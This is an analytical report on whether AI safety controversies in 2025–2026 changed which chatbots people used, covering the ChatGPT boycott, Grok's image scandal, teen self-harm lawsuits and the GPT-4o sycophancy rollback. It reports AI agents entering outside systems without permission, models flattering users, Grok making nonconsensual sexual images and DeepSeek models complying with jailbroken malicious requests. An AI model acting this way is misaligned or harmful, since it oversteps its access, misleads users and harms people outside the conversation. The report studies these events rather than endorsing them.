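The other American figures in Lee's post show a smaller shift. The table gives changes from the day before, with a dash where Lee gives no figure.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
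| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 60%. Lee puts the fall in ChatGPT's daily users at only 2% compared with the week before. The fall looks larger when a weekend is compared with weekdays, because many people use an assistant for work. She also reports a 17% fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, but this compares a Sunday with Monday 23 February, so it may partly reflect the same weekend drop. Worldwide, the number of people using ChatGPT rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

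On Saturday Claude reached first place among free apps in the American App Store, and ChatGPT dropped to second. Apps rise on this kind of chart by gaining new users quickly, and most Americans who wanted ChatGPT on their phones presumably had it already. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. One-star ratings of ChatGPT rose 775% on Saturday, and users left more than 5,000 of them on Monday. These ratings are better evidence of how people felt than of what they did next, because leaving one takes little effort.

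### How many people joined the boycott?

Farrant reported on 2 March that, according to the QuitGPT campaign, more than 1.5 million people had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on its website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported a later claim of 2.5 million, which also combined cancellations, pledges and posts. By June the campaign's figure was four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the campaign as saying it based its count on signatures, social media shares and app usage data.

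These figures count actions, so they could include the same person three times for signing, posting and cancelling, and could also include people who never used ChatGPT. Nobody outside the campaign has published a breakdown. Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*, a news aggregator's summary and therefore a weak source, mentions about 17,000 sign-ups when the website claimed 700,000 commitments. The campaign was then still protesting about the donation and the résumé tool, which suggests that a good part of the later total was unrelated to the Pentagon.

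Even if each of the 2.5 million actions had been a different user leaving, the boycott would have removed only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. The campaign could still have hurt OpenAI if those people were mostly subscribers, but the published counts do not separate subscribers from anyone else.

*Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an argument that switching takes ten seconds and requires essentially no sacrifice. That is too optimistic for someone with two years of stored conversations, but about right for a casual free user. Most people who stayed could therefore have left easily, but they had not heard about the deal, did not mind it enough to leave, or preferred ChatGPT anyway.

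### Did it last?

The rush away from ChatGPT lasted for weeks, and part of Claude's gain lasted much longer. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which covers the first half of the year, ChatGPT's American uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level in the week of 9 to 15 March. OpenAI had amended its contract a week earlier, so the amendment did not end the protest. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before.

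Suppose, as a made-up rate, that one American user in a thousand deletes ChatGPT on a normal day. If uninstalls stayed at three times that level for the sixteen days from 28 February to 15 March, the app would lose an extra 3.2% of its American users, less anyone who reinstalled it. That loss would be noticeable for an ordinary app, but a fast-growing one could make it up within months. In May, ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach one billion monthly users, and TechSpot reports that its user numbers were up 62% from a year earlier. But these figures are worldwide, and growth elsewhere could hide a loss in the United States, where the dispute was bigger news.

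Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* gives figures up to September from Apptopia, another company that estimates app use. Claude's monthly American downloads rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell by more than half to 3.26 million in September, which was still almost five times January's figure. From January to September, Claude's share of the people who open an AI app on a given day rose from 1.4% to 14.9%, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%. People who downloaded Claude only as a protest would probably have stopped opening it by September.

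Many of the newcomers seem to have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. Claude's monthly downloads grew by 6.75 million between January and March, while those of all AI apps together grew by 6.46 million, so the other apps' combined monthly downloads fell by only about 290,000. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month. That average could mean that about one in seven of them quit ChatGPT and the rest carried on as before, or that nearly all of them used it slightly less. Either way, most of the people who tried Claude did not leave ChatGPT within the month.

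### Where ChatGPT's lost share went

ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which calculates shares from the number of different people who use each assistant through its app or website. *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by the end of May, ChatGPT had 46% of the market and 1.1 billion monthly users. Gemini had 27.7% and 662 million users, and Claude had 10.3% and 245 million.

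ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% in the month of the boycott, but EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* notes that it had been falling steadily since September 2025, five months before QuitGPT existed. On that trend, it would have crossed 50% at about the same time without a boycott.

The longest series that separates the winners comes from Similarweb, which estimates website visits. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for the share of worldwide visits to AI assistants.

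| Assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | −15.4 |
| Gemini | 13.6% | 25.0% | +11.4 |
| Claude | 2.3% | 9.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity together | 11.4% | 8.1% | −3.3 |

Gemini took about 61% of the share points that changed hands and Claude about 39%. If ChatGPT's fifteen-point loss divided in the same proportions, roughly nine points went to Gemini and six to Claude. These figures do not track individual users moving between websites. Total visits also grew, so ChatGPT's visits rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September even as its share fell. Similarweb counts only browser visits, so it misses phone apps, programming tools and the assistants inside office software.

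Gemini's gain is the best reason to doubt that the Pentagon deal drove the year's change. Google was not part of the dispute, yet Gemini gained more than Claude did. QuitGPT listed Gemini among the alternatives, and Lee found that Gemini's American downloads rose by 9% over the same weekend, so a few of its new users may have been boycotters. But Gemini comes with Android phones and Google's other services, and its growth coincided with the release of Gemini 3 at the end of 2025.

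Claude did better in the United States than elsewhere. According to Huang, its American share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May, compared with about 10% worldwide. The Pentagon dispute could explain this, but so could Anthropic being an American company that advertises at the Super Bowl. A good test would compare Claude's growth before and after 27 February in countries where the dispute was big news and countries where it was not, but nobody appears to have published one.

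### Did paying customers move?

A developer loses little money at first when free users leave, so subscriptions matter more. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) uses card transactions collected by the company Consumer Edge. In March, OpenAI had about five times as many paying American accounts as Anthropic. The average Anthropic customer spent $63 that month and the average OpenAI customer $22, which suggests that many Claude users buy the $100 or $200 monthly plans. Frommer's chart shows spending on Claude turning upwards around the end of 2025, before the dispute.

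Another card-data firm, Indagari, analysed the purchases of about 28 million American consumers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported at the end of March that Claude had record numbers of paying subscribers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that by late June the number of paying subscribers had grown by about 75% since January. That is much less than the elevenfold rise in monthly downloads between January and March, as one would expect if many people who installed Claude never paid for it.

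In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that ChatGPT had about three times as many American subscribers as either Claude or Gemini. Consumer Edge's estimate of five times came from a different sample, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT's lead shrank, although Indagari's figures also show Claude catching up. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*, citing the Andreessen Horowitz report, adds that only 4.5% of American consumers were paying for any of the three in August. The tenth who spent most accounted for about half of the spending, largely on coding, productivity and creative tools. A boycott by casual users would barely affect this group's spending.

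The same report suggests that Claude's momentum faded in July and August. Claude gained subscribers more slowly, more of them cancelled, and its users opened it less often on their computers. The Tribune's *Claude climbs to third spot on web* reports that ChatGPT recovered after OpenAI released new models and a product for office work in July. Some of the people who switched to Claude in the spring may have gone back, though the data do not identify them. Customers responded to a better product within weeks, and their response had nothing to do with the contract.

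### Other reasons to try Claude

Claude was already rising when the dispute began. Lee ranks it 124th in the American App Store on 28 January. Fortune (2026) ranks it 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, based on another company's download estimates, found that Claude's downloads doubled afterwards and stayed up. It expected about 5 million downloads in February, compared with about 1.2 million in a typical month of 2025. *Anthropic’s Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads* (Perez, 2026) partly credited a new model, Opus 4.6.

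The advertisements cannot explain the jump on the last weekend of the month, which came three weeks after the game. Claude's downloads rose by half in one day that weekend, and thousands of people gave ChatGPT one-star ratings. The Pentagon dispute is the only cause that fits these dates. It is much harder to say why people were still using Claude in September, because every other cause had also had time to take effect by then.

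Advertising in ChatGPT probably pushed in the same direction. OpenAI began testing it in early 2026, and Huang reports that the number of advertisements shown grew more than sevenfold between March and May. Users can see advertisements in their chats, but not the terms of a military contract. In Zou's choice experiment, people would have paid about $6 a month to avoid sponsored answers.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* found that people on social media also cited Brockman's donation as part of their reason for leaving. Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some Americans probably installed Claude to oppose him. They were reacting to party politics as much as to surveillance or weapons, and might have switched brands for the same reason even if the product raised no safety concerns. But in an Ipsos poll cited in EMARKETER's *Gemini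 gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, 56% of American consumers preferred brands to stay neutral on political issues.

Press attention is the hardest cause to separate from the dispute because the coverage was part of the dispute. Claude had about 1% of app users in January, and a quarrel with the president introduced it to millions of people who may never have heard of it. Some of them would have installed it out of curiosity, whatever they thought about the Pentagon. Anthropic had also just made it easier to transfer stored memories from ChatGPT, which removed an obstacle for people who already wanted to switch.

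Claude was also gaining customers who had little reason to follow the boycott. Log-ins through employers' systems, which Similarweb uses as a rough measure of business use, have grown about fourfold since March. Sunil mentions Claude's reputation for productivity work. A product could also grow fast without a moral stand. TechSpot reports that Meta's assistant grew 973% in the year to spring, compared with 640% for Claude, though probably from a smaller base.

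### Conduct, contracts and safe models

In February 2026, two companies dealt with the same customer in the same week, and one accepted what the other had refused. People could compare the two directly, which scandals seldom allow, and this helps explain why so many reacted even though no ChatGPT user had been harmed.

However, people were comparing the conduct of two companies and had learned nothing new about the models. ChatGPT gave the same medical advice on Sunday as it had on Thursday and was just as likely to help a fraudster. None of the reports from that weekend included a test showing that Claude made fewer errors, flattered its users less or resisted misuse better, so users who switched for safety were guessing that Claude was safer.

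Outsiders could not easily measure how much the two companies' conduct differed. Axios described the limits that the department accepted from OpenAI as similar to Anthropic's. The dispute was over whether a contract that refers to existing law would hold and how much protection comes from keeping the models in the cloud, and contract lawyers could reasonably disagree about both. App Store users faced a simpler choice between a company that had visibly refused the Pentagon and one that had agreed to a deal.

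Claude's new users may also have thought better of Anthropic than its record supports. The company had supplied the military for some time and objected to two uses, not to military work in general. TechSpot mentions a later report that the NSA was using an Anthropic model for offensive hacking. Giving up a large contract may reveal something about a company's priorities, but it is not evidence that the company trained its model well or tested it enough, since a careless developer could do the same.

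The alternatives that a boycott recommends are not necessarily safer. Farrant reports that QuitGPT recommended some assistants for their privacy or because they are open source, along with Gemini and Claude. Privacy is part of user safety, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a move towards open models can mean less protection for third parties. Users who followed the advice would have had no way of knowing this.

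Users' preference for visible conduct can still be worth a lot to a developer. If the whole $200 million had been due in one year, Anthropic would have needed about 830,000 new subscribers at $20 a month to replace the revenue, or about 265,000 who spent as much as its average customer did in March. Either number is a small fraction of the 245 million people who used Claude in May, so the publicity may have made up for the lost contract. The supply chain designation was a larger threat, because companies that work for the military might avoid Claude altogether. Anthropic could not have known how consumers would respond, and a developer deciding whether to refuse a similar contract next time cannot count on the president to publicize its refusal.

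Users noticed the 2026 agreement largely because of the public dispute around it. OpenAI had already won a $200 million contract from the same department in June 2025, for a pilot project with advanced AI, but the campaign against the company began eight months later, over a donation. The terms differed, since the earlier contract did not put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Still, most users would probably never have heard of the 2026 agreement if no rival had refused and the president had not posted about it.

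## Have failures of the products themselves driven users away?

In four cases of product failure between January 2025 and November 2026, there is little sign that many users left because of the failure, and one app gained users at the height of its scandal. In one case a chatbot made sexual images of strangers, and in another a company left its users' conversations open on the internet. Users could learn more about the products from these failures than from the Pentagon dispute, which revealed something about two companies but nothing about how their assistants behave.

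### DeepSeek and the security warnings

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and within a week its free app was at the top of the American App Store. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, and Wiz, a cloud-security company, soon found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chats. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February under pressure from the privacy regulator and resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy.

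The most thorough test is a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST (2025). When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. The evaluators were not neutral, since CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Tech war*, 2025). A different jailbreak might have produced a different gap, but 86 percentage points is too wide for the evaluators' hostility to explain.

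The same evaluation reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Those downloads come mostly from developers, who are better able than ordinary users to test a model. But the count runs from the month R1 came out until CAISI published, so it can't show how anyone responded to the findings.

For ordinary users, the best available figures are Similarweb's estimates of website visits. The Decoder (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of visits to AI assistants fell from 6% to 4% in the year to spring 2026. Its number of visits would have held steady if the whole market had grown by half. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives the marketing firm Graphite's estimate of 37% growth for six chatbots. If the whole market grew at that rate, DeepSeek's visits would have fallen by about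 9%. This is only a rough guide, because Graphite's figure covers a slightly different period and includes apps.

The Similarweb comparison also begins months after the first warnings, so it misses the weeks when users would have reacted to them. No published series seems to compare DeepSeek's user numbers before and after the CAISI evaluation. By April 2026, DeepSeek's app had more daily users than Grok's.

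Most DeepSeek users had no need to care about the jailbreak result, because they would never try a jailbreak and the people at risk are those targeted by someone who does. Storing data in China could affect users themselves, but they would probably not notice if anyone misused their data. The only change that outsiders clearly brought about was the revised privacy policy in South Korea, which followed a regulator's intervention.

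### Grok's rise during its image scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and built it into his social network X. Around the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear, and it did. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* puts the number of sexualised images of girls and women at tens of thousands. A press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) gives a campaign group's much higher estimate, extrapolated from a random sample, of more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. The group counted as sexual any picture of a person in swimwear or other revealing clothing, whether or not the person had consented, which probably explains part of the gap. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, counted roughly one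 nonconsensual image a minute on 31 December in the stream it watched.

Several firms track Grok's use, and each covers a different part of the story.

| Measure | Before | January 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the iPhone App Store | 44th (26 December) | 4th | – |
| Share of American daily users of AI apps | 12% (December) | 15.2% | – |
| Monthly downloads | – | More than 20 million | About 8.3 million (April) |
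| Daily users on phones | – | – | 13.9 million (March), 12.2 million (April) |

The App Store ranks come from Sherwood News. The shares of daily users come from the February edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which called January's share Grok's highest yet. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also uses Apptopia's data but gives 17.8% for January. The Reuters figures for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the smaller apps. Both sets of figures show Grok's share rising by more than three percentage points in the month when the outrage was greatest.

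Grok was already growing before the scandal. *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (Apptopia, 2026) reports that American downloads rose by 13% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 29% in the first quarter of 2026, while worldwide daily use rose by 29% and then by 56%. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought promotion on X was the main reason. Apptopia's data cast some doubt on this, since less than 1% of visits to the X app led straight to Grok, and the share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) connects the growth to sexual content. The timing fits this explanation, and many people must have first learned from the publicity what Grok would do.

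Some users could still have left in disgust while the total grew. But Apptopia estimates that Grok's American churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026. A smaller share of its users left during the scandal than in any of the previous three quarters.

Social Media Today cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that downloads later fell by nearly 60% between January and April, and links the drop to X's decision to limit some of Grok's functions to paying users. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026) cites a survey of 260,000 Americans in which only 0.174%, or about 450 people, paid for Grok in the second quarter. On this explanation, people left because the app did less for free, not because they were worried about safety.

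A simpler explanation is that download spikes fade, as Claude's did after March. Rivals were also improving. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok fell from second to fifth in daily app users worldwide between January and April, as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek overtook it. Grok's American downloads did not rise again until August, when xAI released a new version.

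Governments had far more to do with the changes than customers did. European and Indian authorities opened investigations, the British prime minister promised action, and three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. X first limited image generation on the social network to paying users but left the separate Grok app largely unchanged, which may have sent some people to the app. Later curbs stopped Grok's account on X from producing such images, but Reuters found in February that the chatbot still made them on request.

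The people in the pictures were mostly women, while 82% of Grok's weekly American users in February were men. Women who had never used Grok had no subscription to cancel, but they could leave X, and a few people probably did. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that installs of Bluesky, a competing network, rose that week. It also reports that Threads, Meta's rival to X, had overtaken X in daily mobile users, mostly as part of a longer-term trend. X's daily use in the United States still reached a two-year high that quarter. Its churn reached 20%, but had risen every quarter for two years.

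### Chatbots, teenagers and self-harm

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families brought similar cases. In the saved conversations, a court could read the words the families blamed, which is evidence that people harmed by a chatbot's advice rarely have.

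Character.AI made the largest change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that the company would end open-ended chats for users under 18 on 25 November, and would at first limit them to two hours a day. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Character.AI also planned to check ages with biometric scans or government identity documents. Adults would therefore have to give up some privacy to keep a service that was less safe for children.

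Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes young users' objections to it. If the company had listened only to its users, it would have had little reason to act. It soon offered teenagers a replacement called Stories, in which they pick characters and make choices in a structured plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* presents this as an attempt to bring them back, and reports that safety advocates were not convinced.

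Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began. There seems to be no reliable public count since then, and a fall would be hard to interpret because the company had shut out some of its users. Dataconomy reports, without giving a figure, that use by under-18s had already declined noticeably after earlier safety measures, such as notices telling users how long they had been on the app. The decline could mean that the measures worked, that they annoyed teenagers, or that worried parents deleted the app.

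OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the suit. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. There is no sign that OpenAI acted because it was losing customers. By its own count, weekly ChatGPT users rose from about 700 million in July 2025 to 800 million in October and more than 900 million in February 2026. When it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the August suit, many users protested and asked for it back.

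Parents are the customers one would expect to react, but their reaction would barely show in the figures for all users. If two million parents took ChatGPT away from a teenager, the loss would be about a quarter of one percent of the users in October 2025, far less than the rounding in OpenAI's announcements. A useful study would compare households with and without teenagers before and after August 2025, but nobody appears to have published one.

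### Agents that entered other companies' systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI agents had entered outside systems without permission. In the most prominent case, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported.

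Daily use of the leading chatbot apps in the United States fell more slowly after the hack became public than before. In August, the first full month afterwards, daily users fell by 3.4%, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). That figure leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, which Microsoft was merging into another app. August was the third month of decline in a row and left daily use 13.9% below its May peak, so use must have dropped by about 11% over June and July together, or 5.6% a month.

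The leading apps' downloads rose by 1.4% in August, and the time each person spent in them rose by 6.8% if Grok is left out. Apptopia suggests that many Americans either do not share the hostility to AI or fear falling behind without it. Summer holidays may also explain some of the drop in daily use, since students and office workers need a chatbot less in August.

Claude's figures fit a reaction better. Its daily users fell by about 5.8% in July and by 7.0% in August, twice the August rate for the category. But ChatGPT's new products in July could also explain this, and Claude's share of daily users rose from 14.4% in August to 14.9% in September (the September figure is from Big Technology, which also uses Apptopia's data). People who had left over safety would have had no obvious reason to return so soon.

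Worldwide figures for the autumn show no sign of users leaving ChatGPT. Graphite estimated a record 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September. OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. On 2 December OpenAI said that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In February it had reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, so the number of paying users grew by roughly 70% in ten months that included both the Pentagon boycott and the Hugging Face hack.

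In the December announcement, OpenAI said it was extending its personal agents, called dots, to people on the $20 plan. With permission, a dot can log in to a user's accounts on websites and pay for purchases that the user confirms. The company evidently did not think that the summer's news had put customers off letting an agent act for them. The number of subscribers who use dots, or have refused to, is not public.

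There are also no published figures for October and November on how many people in any one country left a particular assistant, and there appears to be no survey on whether users switched because of the agents. The evidence through November rules out a mass exodus from ChatGPT, but a loss of a few per cent in one country could have gone unnoticed.

### Could growth be hiding the losses?

A growing company can lose many customers without shrinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 800 million users, and that each month 5% of them leave and 65 million people join, for a net gain of 25 million. If a scandal raises the share who leave to 6%, eight million more people leave each month, but the total still grows by 17 million. Anyone looking for the effect of a scandal therefore has to look for slower growth.

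ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user totals that OpenAI has announced over the years, which allow a crude version of this test. The monthly averages are approximate because OpenAI announces round numbers.

| Period | Weekly ChatGPT users | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to July 2025 | 500 million to about 700 million | 50 million |
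| July to October 2025 | About 700 million to 800 million | 33 million |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to over 900 million | 25 million |
| February to August 2026 | Over 900 million to over 1 billion | 17 million |
| August to late September 2026 | Over 1 billion to 1.2 billion | About 100 million |

Growth slowed after July 2025, and the first suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death came in August. Growth slowed again during the months of the Pentagon boycott. Hidden losses of users would produce this pattern.

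American app data confirm that ChatGPT was losing users even as its worldwide total grew. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that its daily users in the United States had fallen for four months in a row. Its share of daily users among the seven leading apps dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026.

But Gemini gained about 12 of those 15 points, and a safety scandal doesn't explain that well. Google was a defendant in the Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, so it was not an obvious alternative for people leaving ChatGPT over the treatment of teenagers. Gemini's place on Android phones and its new model are likelier causes. Adding users also gets harder once an assistant has 700 million, because fewer people remain who have never tried it.

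The last row of the table is evidence against hidden losses from the agent incidents, because ChatGPT grew fastest while those incidents were in the news. If they drove users away, something else brought in many more. Growth may have slowed again afterwards, since OpenAI was still reporting over 1.2 billion users on 2 December, more than two months later. Growth could have nearly stopped, or the company could have been waiting for the next round number before updating its figure.

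Chatbot apps visibly lost users in the American market in summer 2026, before most of the news about agents. ChatGPT's daily app users fell by 1.7% in June, according to the July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), but its share rose for the first time in eleven months because its rivals were losing users faster.

User growth probably hides some people who left over safety, but there is no good estimate of how many. In every case here, a cause other than safety explains the slowdown at least as well. Grok is the only case with a direct estimate of departures, and Apptopia estimated that they fell.

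### Why so few people moved

As in the Equifax breach, most of the people harmed were not customers. Grok's victims were the people in the photographs, and the first known target of OpenAI's agents was a company. But in the self-harm cases, families blamed the product for harm to its own users. Even then, a teenager attached to a chatbot is in a poor position to judge it, and a parent may not know that the child uses one.

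The agent incidents also gave customers little reason to prefer one company to another. Four of the largest developers had disclosed similar failures within three months, so a user who left OpenAI for Anthropic or Google would have moved to another company that had disclosed them. Hirschman described this kind of competition, in which disappointed customers only move from one company to another.

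Someone who followed the news closely also could not have worked out which developer was safest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's agents break into outside systems ten times a year, and the company detects and discloses eight of the break-ins. A careless company's agents do so twenty times, but the company detects only six. Someone who counted headlines would choose the careless company, although its agents break in twice as often. The counts would be comparable only if an independent body looked equally hard for break-ins at both companies.

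Leaving an assistant may be more disruptive than surveys suggest. Apptopia found in July that 86% of people used just one chatbot, and Big Technology put the figure at over 80% in October. In the surveys by Awan and colleagues and by Zou, about four in five people had tried a second assistant. Apptopia measures active use of phone apps, so it misses people who open a rival in a browser. Both findings can be right, and together they suggest that many people have tried an alternative but few keep using one. For most users, then, giving up an assistant means replacing the only one they regularly use.

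Many Americans were still worried about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. The poll found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults, most of whom wanted AI development to slow down but not stop and thought that companies and the government should manage it together.

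Neither poll asked whether people had changed assistants. But the answers to both concern the industry as a whole, and someone who thinks no AI company is careful enough has no careful one to switch to. She can stop using AI, which may put her at a disadvantage at work, or she can keep her subscription and ask the government to act.

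## Do users prefer AI behaviour that is less safe?

Users who ignore safety leave a developer free to supply as little of it as it likes, but users who enjoy unsafe behaviour or find safeguards annoying push the developer to supply less. Users of AI assistants seem to have both preferences. Many enjoy a model's flattery, or sycophancy, even when it comes with worse advice. Many also dislike refusals, which often protect somebody other than the person asking.

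### How user ratings can reward flattery

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning. A scoring system rates the model's answers to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's scores take into account, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT are one measure of whether users like an answer.

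A thumbs-up records how a user felt just after reading the answer. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and open a candle shop. She can tell at once whether the reply is encouraging, but she won't know for a year or more whether the advice was good, and by then nobody will ask her to rate it.

A company can make its model sycophantic without meaning to, by modestly increasing the weight of users' ratings in training. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a candid reply gets 8 for quality and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 for quality and 9 from users. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and users' ratings the rest, the candid reply scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If quality makes up 60%, the flattering reply scores 7.2 and the candid one 6.8, so training pushes the model towards flattery. In this example, the flattering reply scores higher whenever users'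 ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users noticeably more. It also encouraged anger, impulsive decisions and negative emotions, which OpenAI acknowledges can raise mental health concerns.

The update combined changes to the model's memory of its users, fresher training data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

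Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it through its standard sets of test questions, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the user results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

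By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the withdrawal to users' complaints. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

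Users approved of the update in the test but objected to it within days of its release. This is probably because flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes grating when repeated, and because people could show each other the worst examples after the release. The complaints led to a safer model, with no sign that subscribers had to leave. But this flattery was crude enough for many people to notice, and a milder version could have passed the same tests, pleased the same users and stayed in the product.

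OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. In effect, it has agreed to sometimes overrule its customers' measured preferences, while a competitor that has made no such promise can keep following them.

### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested whether ordinary flattery harms people and whether they like it anyway. The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum's readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models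 took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how this affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, as the person Reddit readers had blamed. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

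The third experiment is the most realistic. Each participant discussed a real conflict from her past for eight rounds with a model that either took her side or challenged her. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so the experiment roughly compares the assistants people already have with a more critical one.

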